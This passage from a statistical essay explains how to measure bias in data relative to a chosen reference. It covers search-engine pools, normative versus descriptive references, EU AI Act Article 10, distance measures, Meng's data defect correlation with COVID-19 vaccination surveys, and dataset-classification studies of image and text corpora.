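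C's score is too low because C supplied a third of the pool. The score rises to 0.63 if the analyst compares C only with A and B. When there are only three or four engines, the analyst should leave the one being examined out of the pool. With dozens of engines, including it would hardly change the score.

Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi concluded from their experiments that the measure can distinguish between engines and that an engine's bias varies with the subject of the search. The choice of search terms made little difference. They recommended a "bias profile" for each engine instead of a single score. But the measure uses only the addresses an engine returns. Chen (2003), in *A Study on Content Bias of Web Search Engines*, objects that this gives a partial view, since two engines with the same score can return pages with different content.

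A deeper problem arises if all the engines share a fault. Suppose the correct share of results from small websites is T, and engine i returns the share

Wᵢ = T + c + dᵢ,

where c is an error that all engines have in common and dᵢ is the engine's own error. The pool's share is the average over all engines, R = T + c + d̄, where d̄ is the average of the separate errors. Engine i's measured gap is then

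Wᵢ − R = dᵢ − d̄.

The common error c cancels out. If the correct share is 40% and three engines return 28%, 30% and 32%, the pool's share is 30%, and the measured gaps are −2, 0 and +2 points. The true distortions are −12, −10 and −8 points, so the middle engine appears unbiased when it is 10 points too low. A fourth engine that returned the correct 40% would look like the most biased. Adding engines brings d̄ closer to zero if their separate errors are independent, but it does not reduce c.

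Search engines can easily share errors, since they crawl the same web and many rely on similar signals of popularity. In *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022) reject the pool of engines as the ideal because the ideal should be unbiased and the engines may not be.

The pool works much better for faults that the engines don't share. In *Measuring Bias in “Organic” Web Search*, Edelman and Lockwood compared leading engines to see whether each favours its own company's services. They found that Google's results linked to Google's services more than three times as often as other engines' results did. Google's rivals have no obvious reason to promote Google Maps, so their results are a sensible standard here. ICLE's *Defining and Measuring Search Bias*, from a research centre that has received money from Google, replies that engines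 compete by ranking pages differently, that Google's users may prefer Google's maps, and that the study covered only 32 queries, not chosen at random. The reply is right that a difference from rivals does not prove harm to users, but it doesn't explain the difference away. No reference sample, pooled or otherwise, can settle whether users benefit.

### How things are and how they ought to be

Every reference so far is *descriptive*, meaning it records how things are, whereas a *normative* reference states how they ought to be. The same data can be biased relative to one and unbiased relative to the other, and pictures of people at work are the clearest example.

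Suppose that women hold 85% of nursing jobs in a country, and that someone asks an image generator or a search engine for 100 pictures of nurses. If 85 of the pictures show women, the output matches the labour statistics but exceeds equal shares by 35 percentage points. If 50 show women, it matches equal shares but falls 35 points short of the labour statistics. If 70 show women, they are under-represented by 15 points relative to the labour statistics and over-represented by 20 relative to equal shares. Whenever the output falls between the two references like this, a developer who narrows one gap widens the other. A developer can narrow both gaps at once only when the output lies outside that range, as it does with 95 women.

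A published measurement shows the same conflict in a collection of text. WinoBias is a set of 3,160 English sentences for testing whether software relies on stereotypes when it decides whom "he" or "she" refers to. It uses 40 occupations equally often, so each has a share of 2.5%. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares these shares with US labour statistics, which it lists as 6.9% for teachers and 5.17% each for managers, salespeople, cashiers and nurses. (Identical figures for four such different jobs suggest heavy rounding.) The paper reports a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1603 and a significant "representativeness bias". The divergence would have been zero if the reference had been equal shares.

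Zhang and colleagues recognise that the equal shares were deliberate. Equal shares keep common jobs from dominating the test, which makes the effect of gender easier to see, so they need no correction for that purpose. The labour statistics are the right reference for estimating how often the software will make such mistakes on text about the actual American workforce.

Equal shares are not always an ideal, either. Gezici and colleagues used them to judge the top ten news results from Google and Bing on 57 controversial topics, such as abortion and medical marijuana. They treated an engine as unbiased if pages for and against a proposal were equally likely to appear. Neither engine showed a bias for or against the proposals, but when the researchers relabelled the pages as liberal or conservative, both engines favoured one side. They chose their topics to avoid cases like the flat Earth,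 where giving both sides equal space would misrepresent the evidence. They also acknowledged that they chose equal shares partly because of cost, since using the actual shares of each view among all the pages an engine had indexed would have meant paying people to label far more pages.

So a normative reference can also be convenient, and it deserves the same scrutiny as Wikipedia in the logic example. Whoever sets the ideal should say why these groups should have these shares for this purpose. Researchers can also use both kinds of reference side by side. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote the makers of SynthBio, a set of artificial biographies with a more even mix of genders and nationalities than the real collection it imitates. The makers offer it in addition to tests "on the world as it is", so that researchers can see how a model does on each.

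### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose". They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of that use. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, and examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination.

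The Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter and required data to be representative, free of errors and complete, without qualification. Read literally, this requirement came close to the absolute-truth premise, and no real dataset could have met it. The final wording ties these qualities to a purpose and allows for degrees.

These duties do not apply yet. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, reports that a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The data-governance obligations themselves are unchanged for the Annex III uses, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The amendment also added Article 4a, which AKOS describes as a legal basis for processing sensitive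 data when this is strictly necessary to address bias and anonymised or synthetic data would not suffice. Without such a basis, a company might be unable to check whether its data under-represent an ethnic group, because it could not lawfully record anyone's ethnicity.

Article 10 does not specify whether "representative" data should be a miniature of the population or cover all its groups, which reference to use, or how large a gap is acceptable. A provider that trains a hiring tool on past applicants could try to match the current pool of applicants or to include enough people from every group for the tool to learn from, and could defend either choice as "sufficiently representative".

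The provider also decides the intended purpose, but the Act defines that purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This limits the provider's freedom to choose a population that its data already match. A company that advertises a hiring tool for the whole EU could not easily defend training data from a single member state by claiming afterwards that it had intended a narrower use.

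## Measuring the gap on known variables

The AI Act leaves open how large a gap is acceptable, and nobody can settle that without first putting a number on the gap. This is easiest for a variable that both the working sample and the reference record, such as age. Suppose a developer has voice recordings from 1,000 people, the software is for all adults in one country, and a census gives that country's age distribution:

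| Age group | Working sample | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50% | 30% |
| 35 to 64 | 40% | 50% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 20% |

The differences are +20, −10 and −10 percentage points. They always add up to zero because a surplus in one group means a shortfall elsewhere. An analyst who wants a single figure therefore has to combine them in some other way.

### Three measures of the same gap

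*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs. If pₖ is the share of group k in the sample and qₖ its share in the reference, the distance is

½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ| = ½ (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no group in common. Its value here means that 20% of the sample, or 200 people, would have to belong to a different age group for the sample to match the census. Because it is easy to interpret, it is the best of the three for a report that non-statisticians will read.

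*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which Chung and colleagues used to compare vocabularies, depends on the ratios between shares:

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.097.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures, roughly, how much evidence each person in the sample provides, on average, against the idea that the sample came from the reference distribution. It suits variables with very many categories, such as words, and comparisons of several samples with one reference. But it has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the sample contains a group that the reference lacks. Its value also depends on the base of the logarithm (in this example, it would be 0.14 with base 2) and usually on which distribution comes first, although the order hardly matters in this example.

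The *chi-squared statistic* is for testing whether chance could explain the gap. It compares the number of people observed in each group, Oₖ, with the number expected from the reference, Eₖ. A sample of 1,000 that matched the census exactly would contain 300, 500 and 200 people, so

Σ (Oₖ − Eₖ)²/Eₖ = 200²/300 + 100²/500 + 100²/200 ≈ 203.

The statistic has two degrees of freedom, because once two counts are known, the total of 1,000 fixes the third. If the developer had drawn people at random from the population, the statistic would exceed 5.99 only one time in 20. A value of 203 practically rules out chance. The test treats the census shares as exact, so an analyst whose reference is a survey needs a version that allows for sampling error in both samples.

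### Why large samples make trivial gaps significant

The chi-squared statistic can also be written as n Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²/qₖ, where n is the sample size, so for fixed shares it grows in proportion to n. With 20 people in the same proportions as the developer's sample, it would be about 4.1, which is not significant.

A sample of a million people might have shares of 30.5%, 50% and 19.5%. No group is off by more than half a percentage point, and the total variation distance is 0.005, too small to matter in almost any application. Yet the statistic is about 208, slightly higher than for the developer's badly skewed sample of a thousand. Collections of text or images often contain millions of items, so an analyst who treats every statistically significant difference as bias will find bias in nearly all of them.

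Total variation distance has the opposite weakness. Chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.017 in random samples of 1,000 from this population and about 0.12 in samples of 20. A distance of 0.12 is therefore typical of a random sample of 20 but far too large to attribute to chance in a sample of 1,000. It makes sense to use the chi-squared test to check whether the gap is larger than chance would explain, and one of the distances to measure its size.

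### What a single number leaves out

Suppose a second developer has a sample with shares of 50%, 50% and 0%. Its total variation distance from the census is also 0.20, but it contains no older people, and software trained on it may fail badly for them. The other measures differ between the two samples, with the divergence rising from 0.097 to 0.26 and the chi-squared statistic from 203 to 333.

None of the three measures accounts for the order of the age groups. Wasserstein distance, one of the options in *A Catalog of Data Errors*, does, because it measures how far people would have to move between age groups for the sample to match the census. If moving to a neighbouring group counts as one step, the original sample needs 0.3 steps per person and the sample without older people needs 0.4.

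The measured gap also depends on how people are grouped. If the original developer merges everyone under 65 into one group, the shares become 90% and 10%, against 80% and 20% in the census, and the total variation distance falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Merging groups can never increase this distance, so anyone can get a small gap by using coarse enough categories. A sample can also match the census on age and on sex separately while all its older members are men, which only a comparison by age and sex together would reveal.

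### Choosing a threshold

The catalog doesn't recommend a threshold above which a gap counts as bias. The voice data count as biased with a total variation distance threshold of 0.10, but not with one of 0.25.

Even a gap above the threshold is only a reason to look further. The catalog classes bias under missing data. Its example of a real fault is a company's register of training certificates that omits many contract workers because departments reported them inconsistently. It contrasts this with breast cancer datasets, which contain far fewer men than women because few men get the disease. Such a dataset can be complete despite the imbalance. A developer might still want more male patients so that a model can learn from them, but that would be a decision about coverage.

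The developer can choose a threshold by working backwards from the size of error that would do harm. Suppose the developer wants to know what share of adults use a voice assistant every day, and the true figures are 60% of the youngest group, 40% of the middle group and 20% of the oldest. If the people in the sample behave like others of their age, the sample gives 0.5 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 48%. The population figure is 42%, so the age gap causes an error of six percentage points.

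This kind of error can't exceed the total variation distance times the difference between the highest and lowest groups, which here is 0.20 × 40 = 8 points. A developer who can tolerate an error of two points should therefore keep the distance at or below 0.05. The two-point limit is still a choice, but people can at least debate it in terms of its consequences.

This reasoning fails if the people in the sample differ from others of their age. The developer may have recruited through an app whose users, at every age, like talking to machines. Reweighting the sample to match the census on age would not remove that error.

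### Meng's identity

Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) gives a formula that covers every way selection can distort an average, whether or not the analyst has measured the variables responsible. It starts from a finite population of N people. Each person has a value G, which here is 1 for people who use a voice assistant daily and 0 for everyone else, and an indicator R, which is 1 if the data include that person and 0 if they don't. The data include n people, so the average of R is f = n/N, the share of the population in the data.

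The derivation takes three steps.

1. The sample mean is the sum of R × G divided by the sum of R. Dividing both sums by N turns this into the population average of R × G, divided by f.
2. Subtracting the population mean of G gives (average of RG − average of R × average of G)/f. The expression in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which measures how far the two vary together.
3. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1 and has mean f, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves √((1 − f)/f).

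The result is

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of G in the population and ρ is the *data defect correlation*, the correlation between being in the data and the value of G. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty.

Suppose the population in the voice example is 10,000 people, so that f = 0.1 and √((1 − f)/f) = 3. There are 4,200 daily users in the population and 480 in the sample. The average of RG is 0.048, and the product of the averages is 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042, so the covariance is 0.006. Dividing by f gives the error of 0.06 found above. The standard deviation of G is √(0.42 × 0.58) ≈ 0.494, which makes the correlation about 0.04. A correlation that most researchers would dismiss as small therefore moves the estimate by six percentage points. It arises because the data include 11.4% of daily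 users and only 9.0% of everyone else.

The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any dataset, random or not. Under simple random sampling, ρ averages zero and its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.01 for 10,000 people and about 0.00007 for the 231.6 million Americans who could vote in 2016. Random selection works in huge populations because ρ shrinks as the population grows, but nothing makes it shrink when people select themselves. Dividing the error by the standard error of a random sample of the same size gives √(N − 1) × ρ, which then increases with the size of the population. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations.

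### When 2.3 million answers are worth 400

Meng's best-known example is the 2016 US presidential election. He used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, and took the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters. He compared their unweighted answers with the result in each state. For Hillary Clinton's supporters, the correlations centred on zero. For Donald Trump's, they were almost all negative and centred on about −0.005, which means that his supporters were less likely to take part and say they supported him.

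Meng also made a very rough guess that all the polls in the last weeks before the election reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If the same correlation applied to them and the race was tied, so that σ = 0.5, the error would be

−0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025.

The polls would put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50% if 0.95% of his supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else.

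A simple random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting this equal to the error in Meng's formula gives

m = f/((1 − f)ρ²) = (0.01/0.99)/0.000025 ≈ 404,

which Meng rounds to 400. He calls this number the *effective sample size*. A pollster who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.07 points, when a margin of about five points would be appropriate. Meng's name for this is the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

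The example illustrates the formula but doesn't measure how wrong the polls were. The correlation came from a survey that recorded less than 0.03% of voters, and Meng applied it to a pool assumed to contain 1% of eligible voters. If Trump's supporters were just as reluctant, relative to others, in the pool as in the survey, the percentage error would be the same in both and the correlation would differ. By holding the correlation at −0.005, Meng in effect assumed that they were relatively less reluctant in the larger pool. The real error could therefore have been larger than 2.5 points. It could also have been smaller, since pollsters usually weight their data.

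Size does help, however, when the data cover a large share of the population, though even a few million records can be a small share. Meng started from a question colleagues had asked him about whether to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or administrative records that cover 80% of the population. By his formula, the records give the more accurate estimate unless their correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. If the records cover only 50% of the population, that factor falls to about 13.

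### Three surveys of vaccination in the United States

COVID-19 vaccination allowed researchers to test the paradox against official figures. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues compared three surveys' estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The surveys had very different designs, and the comparison covered 9 January to 19 May 2021.

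For the largest survey, Facebook invited a random sample of its active users every day to answer questions from the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University. The survey collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000. The news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos ran an online survey of about 1,000 people per wave, reached by sampling addresses.

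By May, the Facebook survey put first-dose vaccination at 70%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021), while the CDC's figure was 53%. The study's preprint, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), gives overestimates of 17 points for Facebook, 14 for Household Pulse and 4.2 for Axios–Ipsos. The last two columns of the following table are calculated from these errors with Meng's formula, assuming 250 million adults and a true rate of 53%. The margins of error are the standard ones for random samples of the same size.

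| Survey | Responses | Textbook margin | Overestimate | Correlation ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | ±0.2 points | 17 points | 0.011 | 9 |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 | ±0.4 points | 14 points | 0.005 | 13 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | ±3.2 points | 4.2 points | 0.0002 | 140 |

For the national vaccination rate, the smallest survey was by far the most informative, though even its error exceeded its textbook margin of error. Official counts can be wrong too, so Bradley and colleagues repeated their calculations assuming the CDC's count was off by 5% or 10%. A 10% error in the CDC's figure of 53% would be only about five points, too little to explain the larger surveys' errors of 14 and 17 points.

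The Facebook survey also shows that a sample can closely match the population on known variables and still be wrong about others. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists the make-up of the survey's American respondents after weighting. 11% were aged 18 to 24, 33% were 25 to 44 and 56% were older, compared with 12%, 34% and 54% of American adults. The total variation distance between the two age distributions is 0.02. Women made up 52% of respondents and 51% of adults. An auditor who checked only age and sex would have approved a sample that was 17 points wrong about vaccination. Checking education would have given a better warning, since 79% of respondents had at least some college education, against 61% of adults.

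*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) found a similar pattern in Germany by comparing surveys from 2021 and 2022 with official vaccination records. In 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59, the median error was 9.8 percentage points. Most overestimated the vaccination rate, although the earliest tended to underestimate it. Surveys that started from a random sample and combined two ways of answering, such as paper and web, were the most accurate, with a typical error of four points. But a random sample can still be biased by who replies. Every random-sample survey conducted only by telephone or only on the web overestimated vaccination in this age group, while some web surveys without random selection did well.

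### What the Facebook survey was good for

Reinhart and Tibshirani, designers of the Facebook survey, accept that it overestimated vaccination but dispute the implications. Their paper *Big data, big problems* (2021) replies to an early preprint of the study, which had equated the survey's 250,000 responses with a random sample of 20 people. They had built the survey to detect sudden local rises in illness, and a roughly constant bias does little harm to that purpose.

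They tested this by ranking the states by vaccination rate. A random sample of 20 Americans is too small to rank 50 states. In simulations for 27 March 2021, when few people were yet eligible for the vaccine and the states had similar rates, it took a random sample of nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well as the Facebook survey did. By the summer, it took 15,000 to 20,000. That is still far fewer than the survey's 250,000, so it lost a lot of information to bias, but far less than it did for the national rate.

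Yang and colleagues later tested the same idea on other quantities. In India, they first confirmed the paradox for the national vaccination rate. The local version of the Facebook survey collected about 25,000 responses a week and was wrong by 37 points on average, while a telephone survey of about 2,700 people was wrong by 14. The median effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the telephone survey. Even after weighting, 66% of the Facebook respondents were men and 74% had been to college, compared with 52% and 13% of Indian adults. They then used the surveys to estimate changes in vaccination over time and, in the United States, the difference between women and men as well. The effective sample size was larger for these comparisons than for the overall rates, because part of the bias cancels when one biased figure is subtracted from another.

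Effective sample size therefore depends on both the dataset and the question it is used to answer. Bradley and colleagues were right that the big surveys estimated the national rate poorly, but Reinhart and Tibshirani were also right that the surveys could still be useful for other purposes.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also object to the correlation itself, because it can rise while everybody's willingness to answer stays the same. The rise that Bradley and colleagues found over the spring therefore may not reflect a decline in data quality. In Reinhart and Tibshirani's example, one half of the population is always four times as likely as the other to answer the survey and twice as likely to be vaccinated. When 20% of the more willing half are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey gives 18%. When 80% are vaccinated, the true rate is 60% and the survey gives 72%. With 30,000 responses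 from 250 million adults, the correlation nearly triples between the two cases, from about 0.0009 to 0.0027.

Bradley and colleagues had mentioned this possibility themselves. It means analysts shouldn't use the correlation to rank surveys from different dates or on different subjects by how well they were conducted.

### Where truth enters

Meng's formula contains the population mean, and analysts cannot calculate the data defect correlation from the sample alone. Everyone in the sample has R = 1, so the sample contains no information about how they differ from people outside it. Meng points out that this has to be so, because if analysts could estimate the correlation from the sample, they could calculate the error and remove it without knowing anything about the people they had missed.

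In the age example, the census provides the outside knowledge. If G is 1 for people of 65 and over, the population mean is 20% and the error is −10 points, and the analyst can then calculate the correlation. The CDC provided the outside knowledge for vaccination. For daily use of voice assistants, there may be no such figure, so the analyst can only borrow a correlation from a similar study or try a range of plausible values. Meng suggested using the 2016 correlations this way for the 2020 election, assuming voters would behave similarly.

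A model of how people enter the sample can partly replace a reference sample. *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology* (Stockham, Washington and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of online workers in New York and New Jersey, who were asked in April and May 2020 about COVID-19 infections in their own households and those of their friends. The researchers drew up four possible accounts of how infection and selection were related, and kept the one that best fitted the survey data. Its estimates for New York City were within 4%, in relative terms, of the officially reported infection rate. The method needs no outside data, but it works only if the correct account is among the candidates, and the researchers used the official rate to check that it had worked.

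The formula also assumes that the recorded values are correct. Meng says that it applies when they "can be trusted", so that someone recorded as a Clinton voter really does intend to vote for Clinton. When they can't be, the total error has two parts:

recorded mean − population mean = (recorded mean − true mean of the sample) + (true mean of the sample − population mean).

Meng's formula describes only the second bracket. Reinhart and Tibshirani give two examples of applying it to the total error instead. In both, half the population is vaccinated. In the first, an interviewer visits a perfectly random sample but is so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The total error is 50 + 0 = 50 points, so the formula gives a large correlation even though selection was flawless. In the second, only vaccinated people respond, and half of them misread the question and answer "no". The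 total error is −50 + 50 = 0 points, so the formula gives a correlation of zero even though the sample is as skewed as it could be.

False answers may also have affected the real surveys, though to a lesser degree. Facebook and Household Pulse asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that people who felt awkward about being unvaccinated could truthfully answer "yes" to this question if a relative or friend had been vaccinated. If so, part of the difference between the surveys comes from false answers to the direct question, and the correlations in the table above overstate how selective the two big surveys were. Nobody had asked the same population both versions of the question, so the size of this effect is unknown.

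Measuring the gap does not require an absolute truth. Meng argues that data quality is relative and should be called "data quality for a particular study", because it depends on the purpose, the method and which records the analyst includes. Bradley and colleagues counted American adults with at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. If they had counted only those with two, the population mean would have been lower, and the error and correlation would have been different for the same respondents.

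## Comparing datasets when no population figures exist

A large collection of images or text has no obvious outside figure to compare it with, because nobody has counted the world's photographs or sorted all its writing by subject, the way a census records how many people are over 65. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, considered comparing image datasets with the real visual world, but gave up the idea because that world would itself have to be represented by a dataset, "which could also be biased". They compared datasets with one another instead.

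### Dataset classification step by step

Their method, now known as *dataset classification*, trains a model to tell which dataset an item came from and treats its accuracy as a measure of difference:

1. Draw the same number of items from each dataset and label every item with its source.
2. Shuffle the items and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a model on the rest to name the source of a single item.
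4. Count how often the model names the right source for the items set aside.
5. Compare this accuracy with chance, which is 50% for two datasets and 33.3% for three.

If the datasets were all random samples of one population, the model could not identify an item's source more accurately than chance. Accuracy above chance on new items therefore shows that the datasets differ.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) calculates how much the classifier's accuracy can vary from 50% by chance. With 20,000 test items, the standard deviation is about 0.35 percentage points, so even 51% would be unlikely to occur by chance. As with the chi-squared statistic, a statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter.

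Accuracy is closely related to total variation distance. In the voice example, the distance between the sample's ages and the census was 0.20. Suppose someone sees only a person's age group and has to guess whether the person came from the sample or the census, when both are equally likely. The best strategy is to guess "sample" for anyone under 35 and "census" for everyone else. This is right for 50% of the sample and 70% of the census population, or 60% overall. In general, the best possible accuracy for two sources is ½ + ½ × distance. A real model may miss the best strategy, so its accuracy *a* gives only a lower limit:

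distance ≥ 2a − 1.

Unlike the calculation with age groups, this method doesn't require the analyst to choose categories, so it can compare whole photographs or documents.

### From twelve datasets to billions of images

Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets that were popular at the time. A simple classifier identified the source dataset for 39% of new images, where chance was 8%. Some of this accuracy was to be expected, since the makers had different aims, such as collecting street scenes or pictures of single objects. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for chance. One dataset was heavily skewed toward side views, and another contained many racing cars.

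Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024) tested three of them in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. YFCC contains 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC contains 12 million captioned images from across the internet, and DataComp contains a billion from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Liu and He trained a neural network to identify which collection an image came from, using a million images from each. It was right for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

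Neural networks can memorise their training images, so Liu and He ran a control. They drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. When the sets were small, the network classified every training image correctly but scored only about 33% on new ones, the rate expected from guessing. Memorisation therefore cannot explain the 84.7%, and the method did not produce a false positive when the sets came from the same source.

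They also tested whether the network was relying on traces of file compression and other technical details that people don't notice. They blurred the images, added noise or changed the colours, then trained and tested the network on the results. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, and it was 68.4% even with images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They concluded that the network was using more than these technical details.

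### The forms the differences take

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to find out what the network was using. They reduced the images from the same three collections to one kind of information at a time and repeated the test:

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
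| Map showing the type of object at each point | 69.8% |
| Paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| Sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

Average colour helped because YFCC's photographs are darker. YFCC also has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more products and graphics on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues suggest that DataComp's makers caused part of this difference by keeping web images that resembled those in ImageNet, an older dataset whose pictures tend to show a single object. If so, a bias in ImageNet carried over into DataComp.

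Text corpora are just as easy to tell apart. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compared seven language-model training corpora, all filtered from Common Crawl. For three with similar filtering, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, a model identified the source correctly 74.8% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% at telling C4 from FineWeb, while the model scored over 87%.

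Layout explains part of this. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting, accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. A method that only counted words, ignoring their order, still reached 63.5%.

An earlier version of the paper called these differences "bias". A later version uses "fingerprints" instead, so that readers won't think of social prejudice. The new word is also better because it suggests that the differences can identify a dataset, without implying that the dataset is at fault.

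### Traces of image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that researchers have misread the high accuracy on images. They start from two of Liu and He's results. Twenty volunteers with machine learning backgrounds averaged 45.4% on the three collections, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) scored 72.4%, though ordinary networks have millions. It would be odd if so small a network were better than the volunteers at interpreting pictures, so it seemed likely to be using a simpler cue.

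They propose image size as a possible explanation. Typical image size differs between the collections, and researchers resize all the images, usually to 224 × 224 pixels, before training. Shrinking a large photograph leaves different traces in the pixels from enlarging a small one, and blurring or adding noise may not remove those traces.

To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures and gave them to three networks trained to tell the real collections apart. When the textures were 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 × 640, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC.

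In another experiment, they shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224, which weakens the traces. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. They also shrank each image, returned it to its original size and kept only the difference between the result and the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88–89%, higher than networks trained on the images themselves.

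The textures are good evidence that the networks use traces of image size, because textures have no content to recognise. The other two experiments are harder to interpret. Shrinking an image also removes real detail, and subtracting a coarser copy of a photograph leaves its fine edges, so the outlines of objects partly survive. Traces of image size also can't easily explain Zeng and colleagues' result with written descriptions. A description of a mug on a white background contains almost no information about how many pixels the picture had, yet classification from such descriptions was 63.8% accurate, so the collections evidently differ in content as well as image size.

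### Clustering by content

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a measure that requires no training on dataset names. They pass each image through DINOv2, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. Its makers trained it to produce similar features for different crops and recolourings of the same picture, which should make it less sensitive to size. A standard algorithm groups images with similar features into three clusters, and the researchers match clusters to datasets in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

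If the collections differed strongly in content, the clusters should match them. They did so with 46.95% accuracy, which Saleknia and Sabokrou call "near-chance". The same procedure reached about 82% on a set of pictures of ten kinds of object, so it can find groups when they are obvious.

"Near-chance" understates a result almost 14 points above chance and slightly above the human average. The correctly clustered images also had clear themes: people, clothing and interiors in CC; products in DataComp; and outdoor scenes in YFCC. This is close to what Zeng and colleagues had found.

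Clustering can also miss real differences in content, because it finds the largest divisions among the images, which may not be those between datasets. Suppose one dataset contains terriers and Siamese cats, and another contains poodles and Persian cats. An algorithm set to find two clusters will probably separate dogs from cats, which gives an accuracy of 50% even though the datasets have no breed in common. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten clusters, but the clusters didn't match the datasets much more closely. Ten clusters would be enough for four breeds, but web collections cover thousands of subjects.

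A simple classifier trained on the dataset names reached 66.9% using the same DINOv2 features. Some of its advantage over clustering may come from image size, which DINOv2 does not ignore completely. The same kind of classifier could tell DataComp images from artificially sharpened enlargements of them 76.6% of the time (chance was 50%), although the content was identical. Clustering scored exactly at chance on that test. It is therefore less sensitive to traces of size than classification, but it probably understates differences in content.

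The method also depends on which images DINOv2 represents as similar. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge this and add that the features may not capture subjects that are rare among the 142 million images DINOv2 was trained on. Those training images therefore act as another reference sample, which readers could easily overlook.

Other networks would be worse choices. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 networks and found that the features of many revealed how an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. Features also gave clues to the make of camera, even when 95% of the picture was covered. These traces were generally strongest in networks trained on images paired with text, and weaker in networks trained on images alone, such as DINOv2.

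It may not be possible to separate content from technical traces completely. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that the two are correlated in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned web images. For example, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. Removing every trace of the lens could therefore remove some information about the subject.

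### Which dataset is at fault

Swapping the names of two datasets does not change how accurately a classifier tells them apart, so an accuracy of 84.7% does not show whether YFCC has too many landscapes or DataComp too few.

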